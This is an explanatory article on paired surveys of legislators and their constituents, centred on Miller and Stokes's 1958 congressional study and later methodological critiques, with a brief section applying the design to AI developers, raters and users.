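# Paired surveys of decision-makers and the people they serve, as a measure of influence and of AI alignment

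## What a paired survey compares

A paired survey puts comparable questions to people who make decisions and to the people those decisions serve, then compares both sets of answers with what the decision-makers did. Political scientists first used the design after the 1958 US congressional elections, to find out how far members of Congress act on their constituents' views. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, where the decision-makers include a system's developers and the stakeholders (the people the system serves or affects) include its users. In both fields, researchers want to know whether surveying both groups can show that behaviour tracks preferences. This is hard to show, as a single vote in the US Senate illustrates.

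On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted on an amendment to extend background checks to more gun sales. It received 54 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed to advance, according to PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013). Heidi Heitkamp, a Democrat from North Dakota, voted no.

A researcher could measure four separate things about that vote. The easiest is Heitkamp's behaviour, which is on the public record. The second is what her constituents wanted. A table in Scientific American's *Senators Who Opposed Background Checks Voted Against Their Constituents* puts support for background checks among North Dakota voters at 94%, though it draws partly on polls by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, an advocacy group with a side in the dispute. The third is the perceived preference, or what Heitkamp thought her constituents wanted. She did not believe the polls, and said that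 calls to her office had run "at least 7 to 1 against that bill" (Talking Points Memo, *Heitkamp Doubts Polls Showing Huge Support For Background Checks*, 2013).

There is little evidence of what Heitkamp herself wanted. Three months earlier she had criticised the Obama administration's wider gun plans as extreme while advertising an "A" rating from the National Rifle Association, according to The Blaze's *Which Democratic Freshman Is Opposing 'Extreme' Gun Control?* (2013). Neither fact establishes what she privately thought of this amendment. A paired survey would have asked her in confidence what she thought of it, and put the same question to a sample of North Dakotans at about the same time.

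*Constituency Influence in Congress* (Miller and Stokes, 1963) includes a diagram, which later researchers still use, linking four quantities: the constituency's attitude, the representative's own attitude, the representative's perception of the constituency's attitude, and the recorded vote. There are two main routes from the constituency's attitude to the vote. The representative may share the district's views and vote according to her own, or she may vote as she believes the district wants.

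The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of three explanations for Heitkamp's "no" vote is right. She may have ignored her state, as the poll and the vote alone would suggest. She may have done what she thought her state wanted, which is her own account. Or, as a cynic would say, she may have voted her own opinion and cited the calls afterwards.

A figure like 94% is a less reliable measure of what constituents wanted than it seems. In late April, Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013) found that 83% of Americans would vote for a law requiring checks on all gun purchases, but only 65% thought the Senate should have passed the measure it had just rejected. The 94% figure, from North Dakota, referred to checks on all gun sales, according to a campaign release, PR Newswire's *Sister of Newtown Victim, Survivor of Tucson Shooting, Faith Leaders and Advocates*,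 which also describes the amendment as covering commercial sales. Some of the people in the 94% may have wanted a different law from the one Heitkamp voted on. So the questions in a paired survey have to be comparable with the decision as well as with each other.

### Congruence and responsiveness

Congruence is how close the behaviour is to what stakeholders prefer, whatever the reason. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, writes it as a function of the gap Y − Y*, where Y is what the legislator did and Y* is what the constituents would have wanted the legislator to do. The function is highest when the gap is zero and falls as the gap widens; the simplest choice is −|Y − Y*|. A yes-or-no vote scores 1 if it matches the majority in the district and 0 if it does not, and the congruence of a group of legislators is their average score. If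 the 94% figure is right, Heitkamp's vote scores 0.

Responsiveness is how much the behaviour differs when stakeholder preferences differ. Measuring it takes data from several districts, or from one district at several times, and usually a regression line, because a single vote by one senator shows no variation. The invented figures below give constituents' average preference on a spending question in four districts, from 0 (spend far less) to 10 (spend far more), and the positions that two different sets of officials might take.

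| District | Constituents | Officials, set 1 | Officials, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 9 |

A scatter plot shows each district as a point, with the constituents' position on the horizontal axis and the official's on the vertical axis. The regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the points. For set 1, the line passes through every point, and its equation is official = 4 + 0.5 × constituents. The slope, 0.5, is the usual measure of responsiveness. It means that where the constituents' position is two points higher, the official's is one point higher. Matsusaka writes the general equation as Y = α + βY* + e, where Y is the official's position, Y* is the constituents' position, β is the slope, α is the line's height where Y* is zero, and e is the vertical gap between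 a point and the line.

Correlation measures how closely the points fit a sloping line. It runs from −1 (a perfect downward line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect upward line). Set 1 has a correlation of 1. The officials in set 2 fall around the same line, but each is one point above or below it, so the correlation is about 0.75. The average distance between official and district is 1.5 points in both sets.

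Officials can therefore disagree with their districts even when the correlation is perfect. In set 1, only the official from district D agrees with the district. Miller and Stokes illustrated this with an imaginary Congress, whose members they sorted into relatively favourable to a policy, neutral, and relatively opposed. They sorted the districts in the same way. The correlation is 1.0 if every favourable district has a favourable member, every neutral district a neutral one, and every opposed district an opposed one. It is 0.0 if knowing the district gives no clue to the member's position. "Favourable" here means more favourable than the other members, so the whole chamber could be much more or much less favourable to the policy than the country is without changing the correlation.

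Responsiveness and congruence can also rank governments in opposite orders when opinion changes over time. Matsusaka imagines two places with a minimum wage of $11. Citizens of the first want $10 and then change their minds to $11; citizens of the second want $8 and then $9. The first government does nothing, and the second raises its wage by $1 to match the change in opinion. Measured by the slope, the second government is perfectly responsive and the first is not responsive at all. But the first now has exactly the wage its citizens want, while the second's wage, now $12, is still $3 too high. Distance is therefore the measure to use for whether people are getting what they want.

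### Influence

Neither number shows that stakeholders had any effect. Influence is the causal impact of their preferences on the decision-maker's behaviour, as *Measuring Political Inequality* (Bartels, 2023) defines it for citizens and politicians. Stakeholders had influence if the decision-maker would have acted differently had the stakeholders wanted something else, with everything else the same.

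Suppose an official who ran unopposed, never reads a poll and always votes her own mind. Four bills come before her.

| Bill | Constituents in favour | Her own view | Her vote | Her vote if opinion were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | for | yes | yes |
| 2 | 60% | for | yes | yes |
| 3 | 40% | against | no | no |
| 4 | 20% | against | no | no |

She votes with the majority on all four bills, so her congruence is four out of four. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the regression slope across the bills is 0.02, so each extra percentage point of public support goes with a rise of two percentage points in the chance of a yes. The correlation is 0.89. By congruence and by slope, she looks like a model delegate. If opinion were reversed, so that support ran 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and she cast the same four votes, her congruence would fall to zero and the slope would be −0.02. Her constituents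 never influenced her votes but happened to agree with them, which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, quoted by Bartels, call "democracy by coincidence".

But nobody observes the table's last column. Knowing the official's own view helps, and is one of the main reasons to survey decision-makers, but it does not help enough here because she agrees with the majority on every bill. A researcher would learn more from a fifth bill that 70% of constituents support and she dislikes than from the other four together.

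It matters in this example that she ran unopposed. If voters had picked her over a rival because of her views on such bills, they would have influenced her votes even though she voted her own mind. Miller and Stokes therefore say that constituency control requires voters to take candidates' policy views into account to some degree. Otherwise, they point out, a representative may share her area's values simply because she comes from it.

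Influence can also exist without congruence. If Heitkamp's account is true, the people who telephoned her office moved her vote away from the majority position in the polls. Whether constituents had influence may therefore depend on which constituents one means. Some philosophers hold that equal influence matters more than satisfied preferences, and they would learn little from a high congruence score.

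A positive slope across many officials is better evidence of influence than one official's record, but it can also arise without influence. Bartels gives the example of defence budgets. A foreign threat may lead citizens to want more military spending and separately lead governments to spend more, so opinion and spending rise together even if no minister cares what citizens think. Policy can also shape opinion, as when people who have lived for decades under a generous welfare state come to approve of it.

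### Matching

In a paired survey, the researcher matches each decision-maker, or each decision, to the particular stakeholders concerned. Studies of legislatures usually match by district. Comparing national averages is no substitute, because it can hide disagreement within districts. Suppose constituents in four districts stand at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the spending scale, and their officials stand at 8, 6, 4 and 2 respectively. Both averages are 5, so a survey that reported only averages would find perfect agreement. Matching by district shows that every official is on the opposite side of the midpoint from their constituents, with an average distance of four points and a correlation of −1.

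Taken as a whole, however, that badly matched chamber has exactly the same spread of opinion as the country, and if it settled on the midpoint of its members' positions, it would choose 5, which is also the public's midpoint. Bartels makes the general point that agreement between individual representatives and their own districts is little evidence of whether policy as a whole suits citizens. Even a chamber that mirrors the public may produce policies that don't, since one party or coalition may control what passes. Matching by district is therefore suited to studying representatives, but a study of policy should compare public opinion with the laws that were finally passed.

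The 2013 vote shows how a national average can hide differences between states. Gallup noted that Californians make up about 12% of the American population and people in Wyoming about 0.2%, so a national poll includes many Californians and hardly anyone from Wyoming, while each state has two senators. Even an accurate national figure could not show what people in North Dakota wanted.

AI systems have no districts to link decision-makers with the people they serve, so researchers need other links. They can match by task, asking the people who judge a model's answers and the people who use those answers about the same set of requests. They can match by system, pairing the developers of one product with its users. Or they can match by topic, asking developers and the public the same question about, say, privacy. Topic is the loosest of these links because no particular decision has to connect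 the two groups.

### Developers, raters and users

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful, so they then collect human judgements. In the classic method, a rater, a person paid to judge or rank outputs, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer, and they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Developers may also have another AI model do part of the judging by applying written principles, in which case the people who wrote the principles play roughly the role that raters did.

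Developers, raters and users can affect the model's behaviour at different points. Developers choose the training text, hire the raters, write their instructions on what counts as a good answer, and decide when to release the model. Raters compare individual answers, and their tastes and mistakes pass into the reward model along with their good judgement. Users shape each answer by what they ask for, but they influence the next version only if the developer collects their ratings or complaints and trains on them.

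The four quantities also apply to AI, but a developer doesn't write the model's answers the way a senator casts her own vote. A developer can therefore know what users want, intend to provide it, and still release a model that does something else. Perceived preference also enters twice. Developers guess what users want when they write instructions for raters, and raters guess again when they follow those instructions. Either guess may be wrong. A model can also please users without anyone guessing what they want, if the raters happen to like the same answers that users do.

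## The 1958 interviews with members of Congress and their constituents

Earlier scholars had mostly inferred that voters controlled their representatives, because they saw members of Congress break with their parties or heard them complain of pressure from home. Just after the November 1958 election, Miller and Stokes, at the University of Michigan, interviewed the sitting House member, the opponent if there was one, and a sample of constituents in each of 116 congressional districts. They then added the member's roll-call votes, which the House records by name.

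Miller and Stokes's 1963 article, "Constituency Influence in Congress", is barely a dozen pages long. Erikson (2006) credited it with setting the agenda for half a century of research on congressional representation and described its interview data as "of the sort not seen since".

### The interviews

Interviewers spoke with 251 of the 285 candidates selected in 151 districts, a response rate of 88%, according to the catalogue entry for the archived interviews (Miller and Stokes 1992, *American Representation Study, 1958*). They asked the candidates which issues had mattered most in the campaign, what they thought about those issues, and where they believed their constituents stood.

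The constituents came from a national survey already under way. According to the American National Election Studies' *1958 Time Series Study*, it covered 1,450 people and was the middle wave of a panel that interviewed the same respondents repeatedly from 1956 to 1960. Miller and Stokes joined it halfway through, after its designers had chosen areas that were not congressional districts. So they had fewer than 2,000 constituents across 116 districts, an average of at most about 17 per district, and critics later attacked the results because the samples were so small.

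Constituents answered eight questions on domestic and foreign issues using a five-point scale of agreement printed on a card, according to the show cards of the American National Election Studies. A codebook entry, *VAR CF0818 FAIR TREATMENT JOBS,HOUSING FOR BLACKS*, gives the wording of one question. The interviewer read a statement that the government should step in if Black Americans were not getting fair treatment in jobs and housing, asked whether the respondent had an opinion on this, and only then asked what it was.

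Miller and Stokes did not expect constituents to have views on particular bills, since most Americans knew next to nothing about what was before Congress. But people did have general ideas about how far government should go. Members of the House seemed to vote on general ideas as well, at least once a bill had left the specialists in committee and reached the whole chamber. The comparison therefore uses three broad areas of policy:

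- social welfare, which took in public housing, public power, aid to education and full employment
- foreign involvement, which took in economic and military aid, troops abroad and help for neutral countries
- civil rights, which took in school desegregation, fair employment and the protection of Black Americans' voting rights

Miller and Stokes ranked people within each policy area using cumulative scaling, a technique developed by Louis Guttman and others. It uses questions that can be ordered so that people who agree with one nearly always agree with those before it. Suppose nearly everyone who wants the government to guarantee jobs also wants public housing, and nearly everyone who wants public housing also wants federal aid to schools. Someone who agrees only with school aid then ranks lowest, someone who agrees with school aid and housing ranks next, and someone who agrees with all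 three ranks highest. The ranks are not assumed to be evenly spaced. Miller and Stokes averaged the scores of all the constituents interviewed in a district to get a score for the district. They also tried medians, which put the districts in much the same order.

They ranked the members twice in each area, once by their votes and once by the attitudes they had expressed in confidence, and the two rankings differed. On foreign involvement, private attitudes and votes correlated at .75 among members who said their votes had expressed their real views fairly well, but at .04 among those who said their votes had expressed their views poorly. So the interviews picked up private opinions that the voting record hid, which is the information missing in Heitkamp's case.

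### How closely votes followed opinion

The table shows how strongly district opinion correlated with members' votes, their own attitudes, and their perceptions of what their districts wanted.

| Policy area | Votes | Member's own attitude | Member's perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | about .3 | .21 | .17 |
| Foreign involvement | −.09 | .06 | .19 |
| Civil rights | .57 | .39 | .63 |

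On civil rights, members from districts relatively favourable to federal action tended to vote for it, and they had a fair idea of where their districts stood. On social welfare, the link between district opinion and votes was much weaker. On foreign involvement, there was no detectable link, since the correlation of −.09 is too close to zero to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

On social welfare, the main domestic issue of the period, a district's average opinion was a weak guide to its member's votes (a correlation of .3), but the choice between candidates mattered a good deal. Miller and Stokes compared the views of each district's electoral majority with the positions of both candidates. The majority's views correlated at nearly +.4 with the votes of the member it elected and at −.4 with the position of the losing candidate. Most losing candidates had never served in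 Congress and had no votes to measure, so Miller and Stokes took their positions from interviews. When they used interviews for the sitting members too, the gap was almost as wide.

### Two routes and three conditions

Miller and Stokes thought these correlations could reflect constituency influence through either of the two routes in their diagram, provided that a member who votes as she believes her district wants does so to keep her seat. They did not count it as influence when a member follows the district purely because she thinks a representative should. In their view, influence is something a person is subject to, and this member could stop deferring whenever she liked.

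Each route has two steps. District opinion has to be connected to the member's attitude or perception, and the attitude or perception has to be connected to the vote. If either step fails, the route is closed. From this they derived two conditions for control, and they added a third about elections:

1. Members' votes must agree substantially with their own views or with their perceptions of the district's views.
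2. Those views or perceptions must correspond, at least roughly, to what the district actually thinks.
3. Voters must to some degree take candidates' policy views into account when they choose.

Attitude and perception together strongly predicted how members voted. Miller and Stokes calculated the multiple correlation, which measures how well a combination of factors predicts an outcome, and found it was .7 for social welfare, .6 for foreign involvement and .9 for civil rights. In all three areas the two factors together predicted votes better than either alone. The correlations could have been much lower. For members who were disposed to follow the administration on foreign policy whatever they or their districts thought, the multiple correlation was only .2.

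Members' knowledge of their districts was the weak point. On foreign involvement, both their attitudes and their perceptions were nearly unrelated to local opinion. Social welfare was little better, and the article does not discuss why votes on welfare correlated with district opinion at about .3, more closely than members' attitudes or perceptions did. If opinion reached the vote only through attitude and perception, and both pushed in the same direction, the correlation should be no higher than about .7 × √(.21² + .17²), or .19. Measurement error may explain some of the difference, and so may party. A district that wanted more welfare spending could elect a Democrat, who might then vote with the party regardless of his own views or what he believed about the district.

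### What the voters knew

The condition about elections was the hardest to satisfy. In districts where a Republican faced a Democrat, fewer than one constituent in five had read or heard anything about both candidates, and well over half had read or heard nothing about either. Voters did only somewhat better, with 24% knowing something about both candidates and 46% knowing nothing about either. Even a vague impression counted as knowing something, and typical answers were that the candidate was a good man or understood the problems. Fewer than 2% of comments about candidates concerned the three policy areas, and only about 3% concerned legislation of any kind. A majority could not say which party had controlled Congress for the previous two years.

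About 84% of the votes cast in 1958 came from people who identified with a party and voted for it as usual. When voters explained what they liked or disliked about the parties, only about 15% of their comments concerned current policy.

By contrast, more than four-fifths of the members of Congress who had faced an opponent said that voters' response to their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. Because that answer combines legislative record with personal reputation, it is weaker evidence than it first appears that members believed people voted on policy. Miller and Stokes also thought members overestimated how visible they were to constituents. Members mostly meet people who write letters and attend meetings, and those people know far more about politics than the average constituent.

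Miller and Stokes still thought members had some reason to believe that their records mattered in elections. Party loyalty settles most people's votes in advance, so a small number of voters who care about a member's record can decide a close race. News media, unions, businesses and local parties also pass on judgements of a member to people who never learn the reasons for them. And a member may avoid unpopular votes so that no opponent can use them, and the record then stays obscure because it follows what voters want. Miller and Stokes believed that most southern members were in this position on civil rights.

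Their example of what such members feared was the defeat of Brooks Hays of Arkansas. Hays had acted as an intermediary between the White House and Governor Faubus during the Little Rock school crisis, and in 1958 he lost his seat to Dale Alford, a write-in candidate. The district's sample had only thirteen voters, but all of them had heard of both men, and each candidate's supporters regarded Hays as the more moderate on civil rights. This is a convincing account of one election, and any southern member who heard of it could conclude that moderation on civil rights might lose him his seat.

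The threat's effect on votes elsewhere is harder to judge. A member who votes with his district for fear of losing has the same voting record as one who sincerely agrees with it, and their voters know equally little. Miller and Stokes concluded that the conditions were met well enough to give districts "a measure of control". For the election condition, they relied more on a plausible account of how members anticipate punishment than on anything they measured.

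### The civil-rights calculation

Miller and Stokes then tried to measure how much each route contributed to the agreement between districts and votes. They published all the necessary correlations only for civil rights. In the table, D is district opinion, A the member's own attitude, P the member's perception of district opinion, and R the roll-call votes.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| D and A | .39 |
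| D and P | .63 |
| A and P | .66 |
| A and R | .77 |
| P and R | .82 |
| D and R | .57 |

The correlation of .66 between attitude and perception complicates the analysis because it could arise in two ways. Members may assume that their districts agree with them, so that attitude shapes perception, or they may gradually adopt the views they think their districts hold, so that perception shapes attitude. Miller and Stokes expected both to happen. They ran the calculation once with the influence going entirely from attitude to perception and once with it going entirely the other way, reasoning that the truth must lie between the two results.

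They gave each arrow in the diagram a number and multiplied the numbers along a route to get the route's strength. They used squared correlations because the square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. If attitude shapes perception, the arrows are as follows.

| Arrow | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a, from D to A | DA² | .15 |
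| c, from A to P | AP² | .44 |
| e, from P to R | PR² | .67 |
| d, from A to R | AR² − c × e | .30 |
| b, from D to P | DP² − a × c | .33 |

The route through attitude alone is a × d, or .046. The route from attitude to perception to vote is a × c × e, or .045. The route through perception alone is b × e, or .222. Dividing each by the squared correlation of D and R, which is .325, gives shares of .14, .14 and .68. (The article prints .14, .14 and .69; the difference is probably due to rounding.) Perception alone therefore appears to account for more than twice as much as the two routes involving attitude combined. These figures assume that attitude influences perception, which Miller and Stokes called the assumption least favourable to perception. When they reversed the arrow, so that perception influences attitude, attitude had no independent role.

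On social welfare, by contrast, the route through members' own attitudes explained twice as much of the variation in votes as the route through their perceptions of district opinion, whichever of the two was assumed to influence the other. Miller and Stokes thought this reversal one of their most striking findings and based their account of American representation on it. They argued that on civil rights, members came closest to being delegates under instruction from their districts. On social welfare, the system looked more like government by national parties, in which voters and members know each other mainly by party label. On foreign policy, members had some of the independence that Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, claimed for representatives, but they often deferred to the president instead of exercising their own judgement.

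### The same correlations with standard path coefficients

Squaring the correlations introduces an error. Miller and Stokes took the term "path coefficient" from Sewall Wright, who in 1921 had published a method for tracing causes through correlations, but they said they were not following his theory. Wright's rules add up correlations along the routes. Squared correlations don't add up in the same way, and in this case the error overstates the role of perception.

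Suppose perceptions had no effect on votes, and members simply voted their own attitudes and assumed their districts agreed with them. If attitude correlated at .66 with perception and .77 with votes, perception and votes would still correlate at .66 × .77, or .51, because attitude affects both. The formula e = PR² would then give the arrow from perception to votes a value of .26, even though the correct value is zero.

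Standard path coefficients avoid this by estimating the effect of each factor while holding the other constant. None of the results below appear in the article; they come from putting its six correlations through the usual formulas. For the arrows into the vote:

- attitude to vote = (AR − AP × PR) / (1 − AP²) = (.77 − .66 × .82) / (1 − .66²) = .41
- perception to vote = (PR − AP × AR) / (1 − AP²) = (.82 − .66 × .77) / (1 − .66²) = .55

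The .55 means that, among members with the same attitude, those whose perception is one standard deviation higher have votes .55 of a standard deviation more favourable to civil rights. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The two coefficients together imply a multiple correlation of .87, which agrees with the article's .9.

Now suppose again that attitude shapes perception. The coefficient for the arrow from district opinion to attitude is the plain correlation, .39. Two more regressions of the same kind give coefficients of .44 for the arrow from district opinion to perception and .49 for the arrow from attitude to perception. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives .39 × .41 = .16 through attitude alone, .39 × .49 × .55 = .11 through attitude and then perception, and .44 × .55 = .24 through perception alone.

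If perception shapes attitude, the arrow from district opinion to perception has a value of .63, and the arrow from perception to attitude has a value of .69. The arrow directly from district opinion to attitude falls to −.04, which is almost zero. This table compares the two versions, with each route calculated before rounding.

| Route from district opinion to votes | If attitude shapes perception | If perception shapes attitude |
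|---|---|---|
| Through attitude alone | .16 | −.02 |
| Through perception alone | .24 | .35 |
| Through both | .11 | .18 |
| Total | .51 | .51 |

Miller and Stokes claimed that perception alone counts for more than twice as much as the routes involving attitude combined, even on the least favourable assumption. It does if perception shapes attitude (.35 against .16), but not if attitude shapes perception (.24 against .26). Perception is the largest single route in both versions, so the article was right that it matters on civil rights. But whether members mainly followed their districts or their own convictions depends on an assumption about how they form their beliefs.

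### Which came first

The six correlations can't show whether that assumption is correct, because both versions give identical totals in the table and fall short of the observed .57 by the same .06. A researcher who interviewed ten times as many members would estimate the same correlations more precisely but still couldn't tell which version was right.

In *The Linkage between Constituency Attitudes and Congressional Voting Behavior*, Cnudde and McCrone (1966) reanalysed the civil-rights figures with a method that predicts the correlation between two variables if neither directly affects the other. If district opinion affects a member's attitude only through the member's perception of it, the correlation between district opinion and attitude should equal the correlation between district opinion and perception (.63) multiplied by the correlation between perception and attitude (.66), or .42.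 The actual correlation is .39, close to the prediction. Cnudde and McCrone settled on a model in which district opinion has no direct effect on attitude. On that reading, districts were not choosing members who already agreed with them about civil rights.

But the good fit does not rule out a model in which attitude shapes perception. With arrows from district opinion to both, that model reproduces the .39, .63 and .66 exactly. It needs one more arrow than Cnudde and McCrone's model, but there is no particular reason to expect politicians to think in the simpler way. Forbes and Tufte (1968), in *A Note of Caution in Causal Modelling*, objected that Cnudde and McCrone had failed to distinguish their conclusions from their assumptions. Without a good theory of whether attitudes or perceptions come first, they wrote, a researcher cannot choose between models that fit the same data. They quoted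 the political scientist Lewis Anthony Dexter, who had observed that a congressman hears most often from people who agree with him, which gave some support to the order Cnudde and McCrone had rejected. Forbes and Tufte also tested Cnudde and McCrone's model on welfare and foreign policy, each in competitive and uncompetitive districts, and it failed all four tests.

The study's timing is also a problem. The roll-call scores in Miller and Stokes's archived data come from the 85th Congress, which sat in 1957 and 1958, so members had already cast these votes when interviewers asked for their opinions. All the arrows in the diagram lead to the vote, but some of the influence may have run the other way. A member who had voted against a civil-rights bill for the sake of party peace might later sincerely tell an interviewer that he had never liked the bill. Having just won re-election, he might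 also conclude that his district had agreed with him. Either tendency would raise the correlations of .77 and .82 even if no attitude or perception had caused a vote.

The diagram may also leave out some causes, and on civil rights in 1958 the obvious one is region. White southerners who ran for Congress had mostly grown up among the people who elected them, and could share their views on desegregation for that reason alone. The path calculation would count that agreement as the district's influence. The condition about elections is meant to rule this out, but Miller and Stokes had less evidence for that condition than for any other.

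Interviewing the same members again two years later could have shown whether their perceptions of their districts tended to change before or after their own attitudes. Region would still be a problem, because it affects both members and constituents in every wave. To separate influence from a shared background, a researcher needs something that changes what the district wants, or what the member thinks it wants, without changing the member's own convictions.

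## Sampling error, correlation and distance

Between 1977 and 1984, critics raised two objections to the 1958 correlations that apply regardless of the direction of causation. The first was that Miller and Stokes had interviewed so few people in each district that they may not have known what the districts thought. Researchers have since found several ways around this shortage of interviews. The second was that even a perfectly measured correlation does not show how close members' views are to those of the people they represent.

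### Thirteen interviews per district

Page, Shapiro and colleagues (1984), in *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress*, put the average 1958 sample at 13 interviews per district. The average opinion in such a small sample can easily differ from that of the whole district, so by chance some districts will seem more favourable to a policy than they are, and others less. These errors are unrelated to how members vote, so they scatter the points on the plot and pull the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

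Its size depends on how much districts differ. Part of the variation in people's opinions lies between districts, and the rest lies among neighbours in the same district. Call the share between districts rho. If the total variance is 1, the true district averages have a variance of rho, and using n random interviews instead of the whole district adds an error variance of (1 − rho)/n. Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured averages that reflects real differences:

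reliability = rho / (rho + (1 − rho)/n) = n × rho / (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

A researcher should expect to observe a correlation equal to the true correlation times the square root of the reliability. Suppose that 5% of the variance in opinion lies between districts and that the true correlation between district opinion and votes is .5.

| Interviews per district | Reliability | Expected correlation |
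|---|---|---|
| 13 | .41 | .32 |
| 21 | .53 | .36 |
| 200 | .91 | .48 |

With 13 interviews per district, sampling error lowers the measured correlation by more than a third. Adding districts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. A survey of all 435 House districts with 13 interviews in each would still give about .32.

Miller and Stokes anticipated the criticism in a footnote. They conceded that a study of particular districts would need several hundred interviews in each, at enormous cost, but said that a comparison across many districts needed far fewer. They also gave more weight to districts with more interviews, which made the weighted average number of interviews per district 50% higher than the unweighted average. Their best evidence was that the Democratic share of the 1958 vote among each district's respondents correlated at .93 with the official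 share, even though excluding non-voters cut the sample almost in half.

The check shows that the samples measured party voting well, but not that they measured opinion well. A correlation of .93 implies a reliability of .86 (.93 squared). According to the formula, 13 interviews are that reliable only if about a third of the variation lies between districts. Party voting may well vary that much between districts, particularly if some seats had only one candidate, but views on foreign aid probably don't. Miller and Stokes acknowledged that the result for any variable would depend on how much of its variation lay between districts, but they didn't publish that share for the three policy areas.

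Robert Erikson reexamined the 1958 data in 1978 and found a much weaker match with the election returns. Page and colleagues report his correlation for the Democratic vote as .60, which implies a reliability of .36. The proportion of blue-collar workers in the samples correlated with the Census figure at only .11. Weighting may explain some of the gap between .60 and .93, but the lower correlation makes it hard to treat the samples as accurate without further evidence.

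Attenuation makes the contrast between policy areas especially uncertain. Suppose that votes really correlated with district opinion at .6 on both civil rights and social welfare, but that differences between districts accounted for 30% of the variation in opinion on civil rights and only 3% on welfare. With 13 interviews per district, the expected correlations would be .55 and .32. Miller and Stokes reported .57 and about .3. The 30% and 3% are invented, and there is no evidence that they are right. But the example shows that small samples could have produced most of the published contrast even if members followed their districts equally closely on both issues.

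The result for foreign involvement is harder to explain this way. Attenuation shrinks a positive correlation but doesn't make it negative, and with 116 districts chance would rarely shift a correlation by more than about .2. If the true correlation had been .6 and 2% of the variation lay between districts, the survey correlation should have been about .27, but it was −.09. So the link on foreign policy was probably weak, unless districts barely differed.

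A researcher who knew rho could correct an observed correlation by dividing it by the square root of the reliability, but the result depends heavily on rho. For social welfare, the observed .3 becomes .34 if rho is .20, .47 if it is .05, and .66 if it is .02. For civil rights, a rho of .02 would give a corrected correlation of 1.24, which is impossible, so opinion on civil rights must have varied more between districts than a rho of .02 implies.

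### Simulated opinion and the 1978 survey

Erikson estimated each district's opinion without relying only on its few respondents. His method uses a regression on the whole national survey to predict a person's opinion from characteristics such as education, income and race, then applies the equation to each district's Census figures. A district with 13 respondents gets an estimate that draws on the whole national sample. But the method misses local differences in opinion that the chosen characteristics don't predict. If region is not among them, a district in Alabama and one in Ohio with the same Census profile get the same estimate of opinion on desegregation.

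Erikson's simulated opinions correlated with roll-call votes more strongly than surveyed opinions did, which would suggest that the small samples had hidden part of the relationship. However, he had included each district's party vote among the predictors. Page and colleagues objected that a district's party vote is closely tied to its member's party, and so to the member's votes, whatever constituents think of the policy. In their own simulations for 1978, the average correlation between opinion and votes was .45 with party vote included and .30 without it. The stronger correlation Erikson found may therefore be partly due to party.

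The 1978 National Election Study gave Page and colleagues better samples because its designers, unlike those of the 1958 survey, sampled by congressional district. It averaged 21 interviews in each of 108 districts. The samples' demographic figures correlated with the Census at an average of .69, which was still far from perfect but higher than the .56 in 1958. To save money, the interviewers worked in clusters of nearby addresses, whereas the reliability formula assumes that respondents are drawn at random from the whole district.

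Page and colleagues compared district opinion with members' votes in 1977 and 1978. They used surveyed and simulated opinion separately and then together, since each might capture something the other missed.

| Issue | Surveyed opinion alone | Surveyed and simulated together |
|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | .33 to .45 | .60 |
| Racial issues | .26 to .41 | .46 |
| Women's rights | .33 to .54 | .59 |
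| Rights of the accused | .04 | .17 |
| Abortion | .11 | .11 |

The ranges cover the separate survey questions on each issue. Adding measures can only raise a combined correlation, which favours issues with several questions. Social welfare and race had three each, so the comparison between them is fair. Miller and Stokes had found a much closer link on civil rights than on welfare. Page and colleagues concluded that this contrast had disappeared or reversed in the new data. The highest single-question correlation on race, .41, came from a question about aid to minorities, which is partly about welfare.

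This is good evidence against treating the 1958 contrast as a lasting feature of American politics, but weaker evidence that the contrast was a mistake in 1958, because twenty years had passed, Congress was voting on different racial issues, and opinion may have come to differ less by region. Deciding between error and change would require more interviews from 1958, which can no longer be done.

The results also depend on which other variables the regression includes. Surveyed and simulated opinion explained 36% of the variation in votes on social welfare and 21% on racial issues. When Page and colleagues added the districts' Census characteristics, both figures became 40%. On racial issues, these characteristics therefore predicted votes well beyond what the opinion measures captured. They may reflect opinion that the survey measured badly, or members may have been responding to something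 other than average opinion.

Adding the member's party raised the figures again, to 68% for welfare and 60% for race. A Democrat and a Republican from districts with similar opinions and populations would tend to vote quite differently. They can't both be close to what their constituents want, and the correlation between opinion and votes doesn't show which is further away.

Page and colleagues also couldn't use answers from the members themselves, because nobody had run a parallel survey of Congress in 1978. They had better samples of constituents than Miller and Stokes but no measure of members' private attitudes or perceptions, so they couldn't examine either route in the 1958 diagram. Such studies remained rare partly because of their cost. Ansolabehere and Jones (2006), in *Constituents’ Policy Perceptions and Approval of their Members of Congress*, note that repeating the 1958 study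 had proved prohibitively expensive.

### How close members are to their constituents

The political scientist Christopher Achen made the objection about distance in articles published in 1977 and 1978. He called correlations "virtually uninterpretable within the framework of democratic theory" (quoted by Matsusaka). A correlation can be high even when the whole legislature is too far left or right, and its size also depends on how much the districts differ from one another.

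Suppose four districts stand at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the 0-to-10 spending scale, and their members stand at 3, 3, 5 and 9. Each member is one point from the district, and the correlation is .91. Suppose instead that the districts are much more alike, at 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6, with members at 5.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 6.6. Each member is still one point away, and the slope of the regression line is 1 in both cases, but the correlation drops to .41. Sampling error doesn't cause the drop, since the example takes everyone's position as known. An issue that divides the country sharply by region, as civil rights did in 1958, will tend to produce a high correlation even if members are no closer to their districts on it than on other issues.

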